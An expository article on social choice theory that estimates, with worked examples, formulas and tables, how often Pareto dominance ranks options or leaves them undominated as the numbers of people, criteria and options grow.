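# How often Pareto dominance settles a choice as people and criteria multiply

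## What Pareto dominance ranks and what it leaves unranked

Pareto dominance is a test for comparing two options when several people have a stake in the choice. One option Pareto-dominates another when nobody ranks it lower and at least one person ranks it higher. The test is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), and economists, voting theorists and engineers all use it. Engineers apply it to criteria instead of people's rankings. A car that is cheaper, faster and safer than another dominates it, but if one car is cheaper and the other is faster, neither dominates.

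Applying the test requires knowing only how each person orders the options, not how strongly anyone feels or whether one person's gain outweighs another's loss. In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) explains why economists came to value this. In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins and others persuaded them that comparing different people's satisfactions had no scientific basis, and from the 1940s a "new welfare economics" used the Pareto comparison as its only basic criterion of social improvement. Sen also points out that the criterion cannot rank options when people's interests conflict, so ranking them requires a further principle.

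The size of that drawback depends on how often people disagree, and so on how many of them there are. Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, quote the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thought that if everybody's opposition counts, "social decision is paralyzed by the slightest controversy". Whether he is right, and how large a group must be before he is, is partly a matter of arithmetic. The answer matters most for very large groups, such as the millions of people who use the same AI system and might each want a say in how it behaves.

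### Three people, five flats

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are choosing one of five flats to share. The table gives each person's ranking, with 1 as the best. Carla is indifferent between flats D and E.

| Flat | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | none |
| B | 2 | 5 | 1 | none |
| C | 4 | 1 | 5 | none |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3= | A |
| E | 5 | 4 | 3= | A, D |

All three people prefer A to D, so A dominates D. D also dominates E, because Ana and Ben prefer D and Carla is indifferent. Some definitions would exclude this second case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the condition called Weak Pareto applies only when everybody strictly prefers one option, so it covers A over D but not D over E. Optimization researchers use "weak" in almost the opposite sense. In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz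 and colleagues, 2021), one option weakly dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion, even if it is better on none, so two identical options weakly dominate each other. The definitions agree when nobody is ever indifferent between two options, because an option that is no worse for anyone is then better for everyone.

Five options make ten pairs, and dominance ranks three of them: A over D, A over E, and D over E. The other seven are unranked, since in each of them at least one person prefers the first flat and at least one prefers the second. (A pair that everybody regarded as a tie would also count as unranked, but the table has none.)

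Flats A, B and C are undominated, and together they form the Pareto set. An option can be in the Pareto set even if most people dislike it. Flat C is there only because Ben likes it best; Ana puts it fourth and Carla last. Any option that is somebody's sole favourite is undominated, whatever everyone else thinks of it. Flat A dominates flat D, so D is not in the set, even though nobody places D below third and Ana and Carla both prefer it to C. If A were withdrawn, D would join the Pareto set without anyone having changed their mind. Whether an option is undominated therefore depends on what else is on the list, although whether one option dominates another depends only on those two.

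### Unranked does not mean equally good

Dominance is transitive, meaning that if x dominates y and y dominates z, then x dominates z. Nobody ranks x below y or y below z, so nobody with consistent rankings can rank x below z, and whoever ranks x above y must also rank x above z. This is how A, D and E form a chain in the table. But dominance is not complete, because in many pairs neither option dominates the other.

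Treating those pairs as ties, as in the Pareto extension rule that Sen studied, can lead to a contradiction. Duddy and Piggins show this with a three-person example, and flats A, B and D follow the same pattern. Ana and Ben prefer A to B while Carla disagrees, so A and B are equal under the rule. Ana and Carla prefer B to D while Ben disagrees, so B and D are equal too. If A equals B and B equals D, A should equal D, yet all three people prefer A to D. Leaving the disputed pairs unranked avoids the contradiction.

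Philosophers reach the same conclusion through the small improvement argument. Suppose the landlord of B repaints the kitchen, so that all three people like B slightly more than before. If A and B had been exactly equal, the repainted B would now be better than A. But Ana and Ben still prefer A and Carla still prefers B, so the pair remains unranked. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) accordingly distinguishes three cases for any relation "at least as good as": strict preference, where the relation holds in one direction only; indifference, where it holds in both; and noncomparability, where it holds in neither. The difference between indifference and noncomparability matters in practice. If A and B were equally good for the group, tossing a coin between them would wrong nobody, but here either result goes against somebody's preference.

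Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem shows how hard it is to rank the pairs that Pareto dominance leaves unranked. With three or more options, no procedure can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into one complete collective ranking while respecting unanimity, judging each pair only by people's preferences on that pair, and giving no one person the final word. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, dropped the demand for completeness but kept transitivity. He found that there must then be a group whose unanimous strict preference decides how a pair is ranked, and that a pair stays unranked whenever two members of the group have opposed preferences on it. If the procedure must also treat everyone alike and meet a slightly stronger unanimity condition, the group is the whole population and the procedure is exactly the Pareto test. Ranking more pairs therefore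 requires giving something up, for instance by gathering more than rankings or by letting some people be overruled.

In *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) follow Sen in arguing that a partial ranking can still be useful in practice when people don't fully agree. They have in mind climate policy and pandemics, where people disagree about how much inequality matters. The flats example gives this argument some support, since dominance rules out D and E before anyone has to argue. The example doesn't show whether dominance would still rule out any flats with thirty flatmates.

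### People and criteria

Testing for Pareto dominance means checking whether n rankings of the same options ever put two options in opposite orders. The rankings can belong to people or to criteria. If Ana, Ben and Carla were renamed "rent", "space" and "commute", every line of the table would still hold. A result about n people is therefore also a result about n criteria, so the engineering literature on criteria can inform the political literature on people.

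*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) explicitly treats language models as the candidates in an election and performance metrics as the voters. On formal-logic questions from a standard test, GPT-4 came first for accuracy, Qwen1.5 for speed and GPT-3.5 for brevity. The paper focuses on majority voting, which produces a cycle here: GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Dominance ranks none of the three pairs, and the same must be true in any such cycle. If GPT-4 dominated Qwen1.5, it would also beat GPT-3.5 on the two metrics where Qwen1.5 does, so GPT-3.5 could not beat GPT-4 on two of the three.

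Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues (2016), in *Can we reach Pareto optimal outcomes using bottom-up approaches?*, prove that when nobody is indifferent between options, an option that is undominated in a small group stays undominated in any larger group containing it. Any rival that dominated it in the larger group would be better for every member, and so would also dominate it in the small group. Adding a person or a criterion can therefore turn a ranked pair into an unranked one, but never the reverse.

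An analyst's options for dealing with this differ between people and criteria. An engineer with too many criteria can remove some. Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Allmendinger (2022), in *Detection of Hidden Objectives and Interactive Objective Reduction*, distinguish redundant criteria, whose removal leaves the Pareto set unchanged, from irrelevant ones, which the decision maker doesn't care about. *Multiobjective Test Problems with Degenerate Pareto Fronts* (2018) contains a simple case of redundancy: a third criterion that never falls when either of the first two rises adds nothing to the Pareto set those two determine. Analysts can also merge criteria. Shavarani and colleagues discuss a study of school menus in which the analysts could have treated repetition within each food group as a separate criterion, but instead combined the penalties into one score before the search began.

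Dropping and merging are harder to justify for people than for criteria. A planner may find that Carla's ranking never blocks anything that Ana's and Ben's allow, and save some computing time by leaving her out. But that finding describes only her present preferences, so it doesn't justify no longer asking her. Merging people is a bigger problem, because to average Ana and Ben into one person, the planner must decide how much of Ben's loss Ana's gain makes up for, which is the comparison that the Pareto test was meant to avoid. Somebody has the authority to make such trade-offs between criteria, but it is often unclear who has the authority to make them between people.

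### Independent random preferences

We can usually look up how a criterion ranks the options. The philosopher Susan Hurley, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pointed out that a moral criterion can order given options in only one way. A person, however, could hold any ranking, and nobody knows in advance which rankings a million people hold, so saying how often dominance will decide requires an assumption about how rankings are distributed.

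The usual starting point is to assume that people's preferences are random and independent, which voting theorists call impartial culture. Gehrlein and Lepelley (2010), in *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences*, describe it as drawing balls from an urn. With three candidates there are six possible rankings, so the urn holds equal numbers of balls in six colours, one for each ranking. Each voter draws a ball, adopts its ranking and puts it back. With m options, each of the m! rankings has probability 1/m!. Pareto dominance then ranks a given pair of options with probability 2^(1−n) for n people, or one in four for three people. On average it would rank 2.5 of the ten pairs of flats, compared with three in the table.

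Real electorates look nothing like the model, and Gehrlein and Lepelley call it an "extraordinarily unsurprising conclusion" when empirical studies find that voters depart from it. They defend the model because good data on full rankings are scarce, and because it yields exact formulas that other researchers can check and that show the effect of each quantity. It also favours no candidate, so it produces near-even contests, where majority voting is most prone to paradoxes. A paradox that is rare under the model should therefore be rarer in practice. Their example is the majority circle among three candidates, which has a probability of about 9 per cent under the model in a very large electorate.

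That last argument applies only partly to dominance. People who share tastes will agree on more pairs than the model predicts, and Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues found that among real preferences over films, sushi and the like, the Pareto set usually grows more slowly with group size than equal probabilities imply. But dominance can also be rarer than the model predicts, because, as Allmendinger and colleagues note, conflicting criteria make it rarer than independent ones do. In the extreme case, two people with exactly reversed rankings leave every pair of options unranked, however well the rest of the group agrees.

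### Three different questions

"How often does Pareto dominance settle a choice?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can differ widely. It can mean what share of pairs dominance ranks, how many options it leaves undominated, or whether any option dominates the status quo, which is the option that stays in force if the group agrees on nothing else. For the flats, dominance ranks three of the ten pairs and leaves three of the five flats undominated. Whether any flat dominates the status quo depends on where Ana, Ben and Carla live now. If they live in E, they can move to A and all be happier. If they live in B, every possible move makes somebody worse off.

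Dominance can settle a choice from a long list while ranking few of the pairs. Suppose two people agree on the best of 100 flats but rank the other 99 in exactly opposite orders. Dominance then ranks only the 99 pairs that include the favourite, or 2 per cent of the 4,950 possible pairs. It still settles the choice, because both people prefer the favourite to every other flat, which leaves it as the only undominated one.

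Suppose a couple comparing 100 flats agree that every flat in the upper half beats every flat in the lower half. They also agree on the order within the lower half, but their orders within the upper half are opposite. Dominance ranks the 2,500 pairs across the halves and the 1,225 pairs within the lower half, about 75 per cent of all pairs. The 50 flats in the upper half are still undominated, so if the couple already live in one of them, there is no move that both would welcome.

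These cases are contrived, but something similar happens in ordinary test problems. Allmendinger and colleagues generated random problems in which a solution consists of ten yes-or-no choices, which gives 1,024 solutions. With seven criteria, about half of the solutions were dominated, although dominance would be expected to rank only one random pair in 64 if the criteria were independent. This is possible because each solution has 1,023 rivals, and a single one that dominates it is enough to eliminate it. Dominance can therefore eliminate many solutions from a long list even when it ranks few pairs.

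The number of undominated options is linked to the chance that the status quo can be improved. On a finite list, every dominated option is dominated by some undominated option. Because dominance is transitive, moving repeatedly from an option to one that dominates it can't lead back to an earlier option, so the moves must end at an undominated one. A status quo picked at random from the list therefore allows a Pareto improvement exactly as often as a random option is dominated. Few real status quos arise at random. An existing arrangement may be the result of earlier bargains that already used up the easy gains, or it may date from circumstances that no longer hold. People who are stuck among the present options can also sometimes devise a new one, and the number of ways in which options can vary then matters alongside the number of people.

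## The share of option pairs that everyone ranks the same way

Suppose n people compare the same two options, and each is equally likely to prefer either one, independently of the others. Dominance ranks the pair only if everyone prefers the same option. Each of the other n − 1 people agrees with the first with probability 1/2, so the probability that they all agree is (1/2)^(n−1). Each extra person halves this probability.

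| People | Probability that dominance ranks a given pair |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 6.25% |
| 10 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 0.0002% |
| 30 | 1 in 537 million |
| 100 | about 10^−30 |
| 1,000,000 | about 10^−301,030 |

The last entry is a decimal point followed by more than 301,000 zeros, but the probability is already negligible at thirty people.

The same calculation applies to criteria. If each pair goes unranked with probability 1 − 2^(1−n) under n criteria, then k randomly chosen pairs all go unranked with probability (1 − 2^(1−n))^k, which is about 14 per cent for ten criteria and a thousand pairs. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this formula on random problems with between 2 and 20 criteria. Their results followed it closely but not exactly, and they traced the gap to small accidental correlations between the criteria. Raising a number to the thousandth power magnifies a tiny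 error in it. If correlation lifted the share of ranked pairs from 1 in 512 to 1 in 400, the 14 per cent would fall to 8.

Rosinger reaches the same rule geometrically in *PIIPTI, or the Principle of Increasing Irrelevance of Preference Type Information*. One option is placed at the centre of a space with an axis for each criterion. The options that beat it on every criterion lie in one quarter of the plane when there are two criteria, one eighth of the space when there are three, and 1/2^n of the space when there are n. The options that lose to it on every criterion fill the opposite corner, which is the same size, so the two corners together make up 2^(1−n) of the space. Rosinger concludes that somebody with many conflicting objectives learns almost nothing from preferences between pairs of options and needs other kinds of information. That conclusion is fair if the other options lie equally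 often in every direction from the centre, which is the geometric form of the even-odds assumption.

### Which assumptions do the work

The share of pairs that everyone ranks the same way halves with each added person if each person is equally likely to prefer either option and people's preferences are independent. Independence fails, as Rosinger points out, when two criteria always put the options in the same order, and adding the second criterion then leaves the share unchanged.

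If two people rank the options in exactly opposite orders, dominance ranks no pair, but partial conflict can also greatly reduce the share of pairs it ranks. Suppose n people may divide a sum of money in any way, including leaving some of it unspent, and every division is equally likely. Call the sum 1 and let y1, …, yn be what each person gets in a given division. The share of all divisions that give nobody more than this one does is n! × y1 × … × yn. Averaging over all divisions gives (n!)²/(2n)!, and doubling that covers both directions. For two people, dominance then ranks one pair in three, compared with one in two if their rankings were independent. For ten people it ranks one pair in 92,378, compared with one in 512 under independence. Rosinger uses the same set of outcomes to show that in high dimensions nearly all the possibilities lie close to the boundary. With twenty people, almost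 two thirds of the divisions hand out at least 95 per cent of the money, and when two divisions both hand out nearly everything, one can dominate the other only if they are nearly identical.

The 2^(1−n) rule only needs even odds on each pair, a weaker assumption than independent random preferences, which make every ranking equally likely. Gehrlein and Lepelley's dual culture condition, under which each ranking is as likely as its exact reverse, is enough. In one of their examples, the only possible rankings of three candidates are A-B-C and C-B-A, so B always comes in the middle, yet the probability that dominance ranks a given pair is still 2^(1−n).

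The choice of what to randomize matters much more. Winkler's *Random orders* (1985) began the study of the model used here, the partial ranking on which several people's random rankings agree. One could instead pick a partial ranking at random from all the possible partial rankings of m options. According to *The dimension of sparse and co-sparse random graph orders* (2025), work by Kleitman and Rothschild from around 1970 implies that when m is large, such a ranking almost always has just three layers and orders about 3m²/16 of the roughly m²/2 pairs. That is 37.5 per cent, between the table's figures for two and three people. But this model contains no people, so it cannot show what happens as a group grows. The share falls exponentially only because each added person brings a separate ranking that can conflict with the others.

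In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman defined the "power of a collectivity to act" as the share of all possible combinations of yes-or-no votes that would pass a proposal. This is a one-directional version of the share of pairs that everyone ranks the same way. *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) calculates it for several voting rules. A simple majority gives 1/2. If any one of n members can act alone, as with a fire alarm, the share is 1 − 2^−n, since only a unanimous "no" prevents action. Unanimity gives 2^−n, half the share of pairs ranked the same way, because it counts the case where everyone prefers the proposal to the status quo but not the case where everyone prefers the status quo.

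All 27 governments in the Council of the European Union vote in favour in only one of 134 million possible voting patterns, a share of 2^−27. By contrast, 13.2 per cent of the patterns reach the Council's qualified majority, which needs 15 states with 65 per cent of the population, according to *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2023). Both figures treat each vote as a coin toss, which Leech stresses represents members' right to vote either way and is not a claim about how they behave. Petróczy and Csató think members' preferences are similar rather than independent, since support from some countries makes support from others more likely. The comparison still shows how much a unanimity rule relies on shared interests or bargaining to reach agreement.

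### Ranked pairs in a long list

A low probability for each pair could still leave something ranked if there are enough pairs. A list of m options contains m(m−1)/2 of them, so the expected number of ranked pairs is

m(m−1)/2 × 2^(1−n) = m(m−1)/2^n.

For five flats and thirty flatmates, the expected number of pairs that everyone ranks the same way is about one 54-millionth, so dominance would almost certainly rule out no flats. For three flatmates, the expected number is 2.5. With m options and n people, it falls below one once 2^n exceeds m(m−1), at roughly n = 2 log₂ m.

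| Options | Pairs | People needed to bring the expected number below one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 20 |
| 1 million | about 500 billion | 40 |
| 1 billion | about 5 × 10^17 | 60 |

For a thousand options, the expected number of pairs that everyone ranks the same way is 1.9 with 19 people and 0.95 with 20. Doubling the number of options roughly quadruples the number of pairs, which offsets only two more people. With a million people whose preferences are independent, it would take about 10^150,515 options for the expected number of such pairs to reach one.

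This calculation uses the same two assumptions as before. It doesn't require different pairs to be independent, because expected values add up either way. But an expected number near one doesn't guarantee a good chance of finding a ranked pair. In the dual culture, for example, each of 20 people ranks a thousand options either from first to last or in exactly the reverse order, with equal probability. The expected number of ranked pairs is still 0.95. But there is only a 1 in 524,288 chance that all 20 people choose the same order, in which case dominance ranks all 499,500 pairs. Otherwise, it ranks none.

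With independent random preferences, the expected number of ranked pairs is a much better guide, as Ilienko and Jin (2026) prove in *Pareto points in growing dimensions* for lists whose length m grows without limit. If the number of people exceeds 2 log₂ m by an ever larger margin, the probability that any pair is ranked tends to zero. If it falls short by an ever larger margin, the number of dominated options grows without bound. If the number of people minus 2 log₂ m settles at a constant c, the number of dominated options follows a Poisson distribution (the usual distribution for counts of rare events) with mean 2^−c, and hardly any option is in more than one ranked pair. As an approximation for a thousand options, this gives about a 39 per cent chance that 20 people leave every pair unranked, and a 97 per cent chance that 25 people do.

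As people are added, chains of three or more ranked options, such as A, D and E among the flats, disappear sooner than ranked pairs. Bollobás and Brightwell (1995), in *Random high-dimensional orders*, show that chains of t options vanish abruptly at about (t/ln t!) × ln m people. For t = 2 this is the 2 log₂ m found above, and for t = 3 it is about 1.67 × ln m. In a list of a thousand options, chains of three therefore disappear at about 12 people, while there may still be a ranked pair at 20. Between 12 and 20 people, dominance can occasionally rule out an option but can hardly ever put three in order.

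### When nearly everyone prefers the same option

Most people prefer some options to others by a wide margin, so even odds are a harsh test. Suppose instead that each person prefers x to y with probability p, independently of the rest. All n people prefer x with probability p^n, and all prefer y with probability (1−p)^n, so dominance ranks the pair with probability

p^n + (1−p)^n.

At p = 1/2 this is 2^(1−n) again, and any other p gives a larger value. When p is close to 1, the second term is negligible.

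| Probability that each person prefers x | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | about 10^−46 | effectively zero |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | effectively zero |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | effectively zero |
| 0.999999 | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

Few political preferences are shared by as many as 99 people in 100. Even for one that is, a randomly chosen group of ten has a 90 per cent chance of being unanimous, a group of a hundred has a 37 per cent chance, and a group of a thousand has a 0.004 per cent chance.

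When p is close to 1, the probability of unanimity is about e^−λ, where λ = n(1−p) is the expected number of dissenters. The recurring 37 per cent is 1/e, which is the value when λ is one. An even chance of unanimity requires λ to be ln 2, or about 0.69. For a million people, that means a dissent rate of about seven in ten million.

Real votes rarely come near that rate. When Norwegians voted in August 1905 on ending the union with Sweden, 368,208 voted yes and 184 voted no, or about one dissenter in 2,000 voters. It was one of the most lopsided national referendum results ever. A random group of about 1,400 of those voters would have had an even chance of being unanimous. The whole electorate was not unanimous, so the Pareto test leaves the two options unranked, as it would have after an even split.

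This result depends mainly on the dissent rate staying the same as the group grows. It also assumes that people's preferences are independent and that everyone has the same p. If 99 of 100 people are certain to prefer x and one is certain to prefer y, the average probability of preferring x is 0.99, as in the table, but the probability of unanimity is zero instead of 37 per cent. For a given average, differences between people can only lower the chance that everybody prefers x, because the product of their probabilities is largest when they are all equal. Variation in p from pair to pair, also for a given average, raises the share of pairs that everyone ranks the same way, since a few pairs with almost no dissenters can supply most of them.

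### People who don't mind either way

So far everyone has had a preference. But many choices leave most people unaffected, and the Pareto test lets indifferent people pass. Suppose each person is indifferent between x and y with probability t, and otherwise prefers either one with equal probability. A person does not object to x if they are indifferent or prefer x, which has probability t + (1−t)/2 = (1+t)/2. Nobody objects to x with probability ((1+t)/2)^n. That includes the case in which all n people are indifferent, which has probability t^n and doesn't count as dominance because nobody gains. Subtracting it and doubling the result, to cover dominance in either direction, gives

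2[((1+t)/2)^n − t^n].

With t = 0.9, meaning that on average nine people in ten are indifferent between the two options, dominance ranks the pair 50 per cent of the time for a group of ten and 1.2 per cent of the time for a group of a hundred. Without indifference, it ranks the pair 0.2 per cent of the time for a group of ten.

Adding people no longer always reduces the share. One person with t = 0.9 ranks only 10 per cent of pairs and regards the rest as ties. More people break more ties, and the share rises to about 52 per cent at 13 people. It then falls, because each extra person turns more ranked pairs into conflicts than ties into ranked pairs. This is why we had to assume that nobody is indifferent when we showed earlier that an extra person can never turn an unranked pair into a ranked one.

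The formula is easier to understand if one counts only the people with a preference. If k people have one, and k is at least 1, dominance ranks the pair with probability 2^(1−k), however many others are indifferent. The share for the whole group is the average of this probability over the possible values of k. In the group of a hundred, k averages ten, for which the table at the start gives 0.2 per cent. The true figure is six times higher because k varies, and the occasional group in which only four or five people have a preference raises the average far more than a group with fifteen lowers it.

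So population size matters only through the number of people who have a preference. Suppose that in a population of a million, ten people on average care about the choice (t = 0.99999). Dominance then ranks the pair with probability 1.3 per cent, nearly the same as for the hundred people above. If one person in ten cares, about 100,000 people have a preference and the probability is about 10^−22,276. The 1.3 per cent figure applies only if everyone else really is indifferent. People who merely haven't heard of the choice may have a preference once they learn about it, in which case t is lower than it seemed.

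This result depends on the definition of dominance and on what counts as indifference. Under the stricter Weak Pareto condition, a single indifferent person blocks the ranking, so the probability for ten people with t = 0.9 would be 2 × 0.05^10, about two in ten trillion, instead of 50 per cent. Rosinger's definition of a preference lets one option beat another even if it is negligibly worse on some criterion, although his calculation assumes that there are no ties. The more differences people treat as negligible, the higher t is and the more pairs dominance can rank.

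Indifference and lopsided preferences can also combine. Suppose a change affects one person in a hundred, or 10,000 people in a population of a million, and most of those affected like it. For an even chance that nobody objects, the expected number of objectors must again be 0.69, or about seven per 100,000 people affected. That rate is a hundred times the seven per ten million allowed when everyone is affected, but about a seventh of the rate of dissent in the Norwegian vote.

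## How many options remain undominated

If ten people with independent random preferences rank a thousand options, they all agree on the order of about 976 pairs. On average, 765 of the options have no rival that everybody prefers, and the other 235 have about four such rivals each. The number of agreed pairs alone doesn't determine how many options remain undominated, because the same number of pairs could be spread across nearly all the options or concentrated on a few bad ones.

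The 765 comes from a formula by Barry O'Neill. O'Neill (1978), in *The Number of Outcomes in the Pareto-Optimal Set of Discrete Bargaining Games*, considered n players bargaining over m possible outcomes under independent random preferences. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues give his formula for the expected number of undominated options, which is

E(m,n) = C(m,1)/1^(n−1) − C(m,2)/2^(n−1) + C(m,3)/3^(n−1) − … ± C(m,m)/m^(n−1),

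where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i options out of m. More compactly, it is the sum over i from 1 to m of (−1)^(i+1) C(m,i)/i^(n−1). For five flats and three people this gives 5 − 10/4 + 10/9 − 5/16 + 1/25, or about 3.34. Ana, Ben and Carla had three.

### Where the formula comes from

If Ana places a flat 20 per cent of the way down her list, a randomly chosen rival has a 20 per cent chance of being above it. If the n people place the flat at fractions u1, u2, …, un of the way down, the chance that a given rival is above it on every list is the product P = u1 × u2 × … × un. The flat is undominated if none of its m − 1 rivals is above it on every list, which has probability (1 − P)^(m−1).

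Multiplying out this power gives 1 − (m−1)P + C(m−1,2)P² − …. Under independent random preferences, each u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average of u^r is 1/(r+1) and the average of P^r is 1/(r+1)^n. Substituting these averages gives one flat's chance of survival. Multiplying by m gives the expected number of survivors, which is O'Neill's sum because m × C(m−1,r)/(r+1) equals C(m,r+1).

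The formula is exact but hard to use for long lists. With a thousand options and eight people, some of its terms are larger than 10^280, and they cancel to leave 537. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so the rounding errors are far larger than the answer. Jacobovic and Zuk ran into this problem in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum* (2021) and calculated the numbers by adding one person at a time.

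### Adding one person at a time

If the options are sorted by the last person's ranking, from best to worst, only those above the j-th option can dominate it, because the last person prefers it to everything below. The last person prefers every option above it, so the j-th option is undominated exactly when it is undominated among the first j options in the other n − 1 people's rankings.

In the flats example, let Ben be the last person. His order is C, A, D, E, B. Flat C survives because it comes first. Flat A survives because Ana and Carla both prefer it to C. Flat A dominates D and E because Ana and Carla, like Ben, prefer it to both. Flat B is last on Ben's list, but no flat can dominate it because it is Carla's favourite. The survivors are A, B and C, as before.

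With independent rankings, the last person's order says nothing about what the others think, so the first j options are just a random set of j options to them. They leave E(j,n−1) of these undominated on average, and the j-th option is as likely as any other to be among them. Its chance of survival is therefore E(j,n−1)/j, and adding up over the whole list gives

E(m,n) = E(1,n−1)/1 + E(2,n−1)/2 + … + E(m,n−1)/m.

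With one person, exactly one option is undominated, so the first column of the table is all ones. Every other entry is the entry above it plus 1/n times the entry to its left, where n is the number of options in that row.

| Options | 1 person | 2 people | 3 people | 4 people | 5 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.83 | 2.36 | 2.66 | 2.82 |
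| 4 | 1 | 2.08 | 2.88 | 3.38 | 3.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.28 | 3.34 | 4.05 | 4.48 |
| 6 | 1 | 2.45 | 3.75 | 4.67 | 5.26 |
| 7 | 1 | 2.59 | 4.12 | 5.26 | 6.01 |
| 8 | 1 | 2.72 | 4.46 | 5.82 | 6.74 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.83 | 4.77 | 6.35 | 7.44 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.93 | 5.06 | 6.86 | 8.13 |

For ten options and three people, for example, the entry is 4.77 + 2.93/10 = 5.06. If preferences are independent, two people eliminate about seven of the ten options on average, but five people eliminate fewer than two. Ten people leave an average of 9.92 options undominated, so they usually eliminate none.

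The two-person column lists the harmonic numbers, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m for m options. *On expected number of maximal points in polytopes* points out that these are also the expected number of records in a random sequence. An option on Ana's list survives if Ben likes it better than every option above it, which makes it a new record for Ben. For a long list, the sum is about ln m + 0.577.

O'Neill also found the full distribution of the number of undominated options for two people, which *Classification of Two-Person Ordinal Bimatrix Games*, by Bárány, Lee and Shubik, uses to describe how competitive a two-player game is. The variance is about ln m + 0.577 − π²/6. A couple with independent tastes choosing among 100 flats would therefore be left with about five, give or take two. They have a 1 in 100 chance of sharing a favourite, which would leave only that flat. More generally, n people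 are left with a single option only if it is everybody's favourite, because each person's favourite is undominated. The probability of this is 1/m^(n−1), or 1 in 10,000 for three people and 100 flats. Two or three people can therefore usually shorten a list a great deal, but rarely to one option.

### Long lists and large groups

The share of options that remain undominated tends to fall as the list grows, because each extra option may be one that everybody prefers to another. It tends to rise as the group grows, because each extra person may disagree with a preference the others share. The table shows the expected number of undominated options.

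| People | Of 1,000 options | Of 1 million options |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 14 |
| 3 | 29 | 104 |
| 5 | 157 | 1,880 |
| 8 | 537 | 30,700 |
| 10 | 765 | 103,000 |
| 15 | 980 | 533,000 |
| 20 | 999 | 895,000 |

If the number of people stays fixed while the list grows, the number of survivors grows very slowly, approximately as

(ln m)^(n−1)/(n−1)!.

This follows from adding one person at a time. For two people, the sum of 1/j over the list is about ln m. For three, the sum of (ln j)/j is about (ln m)²/2, and each further person raises the power by one. Any fixed power of ln m becomes tiny compared with m as m grows, so the share of options left undominated tends to zero. With three people, 2.9 per cent of a thousand options remain undominated, but only 0.01 per cent of a million.

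The approximation is accurate only when the list of options is very long relative to the number of people. For five people and a million options, it gives 1,518 undominated options, when the true figure is 1,880. For ten people and a thousand options, it gives 99 instead of 765. Once the number of people exceeds ln m, adding more people lowers the approximation, although it cannot lower the true number.

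If the list stays fixed while the group grows, nearly every option ends up undominated. How large the group must be depends on the product P, the chance that a given rival is above an option on everyone's list. The natural logarithm of each person's fraction u averages −1, so P is typically around e^−n. A typical option then has about m × e^−n rivals that dominate it, which is one when n equals ln m. When the expected number of such rivals is one, the chance of having none is only about 37 per cent, so slightly more people are needed before half the options are undominated. A closer calculation puts the halfway point at about ln m + 0.9 people for long lists, so ln m + 1 is a good rule of thumb.

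| Options | ln m + 1 | Share surviving just before halfway | Share surviving just after halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 40% with 7 people | 54% with 8 people |
| 1 million | 14.8 | 43% with 14 people | 53% with 15 people |
| 1 billion | 21.7 | 45% with 21 people | 53% with 22 people |

The shares for a thousand and a million options come from the exact recurrence, and those for a billion come from an approximation. For dominance to still eliminate half of the options, making the list a thousand times longer allows only about seven more people. With a million people whose preferences are independent, the list would need about 10^434,294 options.

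Jacobovic and Zuk prove that the threshold is ln m people. As the list grows, the chance that a given option survives tends to zero if the number of people stays below a fixed fraction of ln m, and to one if it stays above ln m times a fixed number greater than one. They also report an earlier formula by Hsien-Kuei Hwang in which the surviving share near the threshold follows a normal curve centred on ln m, with a standard deviation of √(ln m). For a thousand options and seven people, Hwang's formula gives 51 per cent instead of 40, because it leaves out the extra 0.9 of a person, which matters less as the list grows. The formula correctly implies a gradual change. For a million options, the surviving share rises from 10 per cent with ten people to about 89 per cent with twenty.

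The last few dominated options disappear only with many more people, about 2 log₂ m, or 20 for a thousand options. This threshold is higher because the average of P, 2^−n, is much larger than its typical value, e^−n. A few options do badly with everybody, which raises the average, and they remain dominated after most others have become undominated. Near the end, however, even they are dominated by only one rival each. Ilienko and Jin show that the expected number of options with exactly two dominating rivals tends to zero beyond roughly 2.718 ln m − ½ ln(ln m) people, which is about 18 for a thousand options, and that the same threshold applies to any fixed number of rivals above two. Withdrawing an option at that stage would therefore usually leave any option it had dominated undominated.

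*From Gaussian to stable and back* (Bhattacharjee, Ilienko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the number of dominated options varies around its average. For very long lists of m options, the variation follows the normal curve until the number of people reaches about 2.32 ln m. Between 2.32 and 2.46 ln m it follows a skewed distribution, because an occasional option that everyone ranks highly dominates unusually many others. Beyond 2.46 ln m the normal curve returns, until so few dominated options are left that their number follows the Poisson distribution. For a thousand options the skewed range would lie between 16 and 17 people, so the result matters more for the theory than for any real group.

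### The same count under other names

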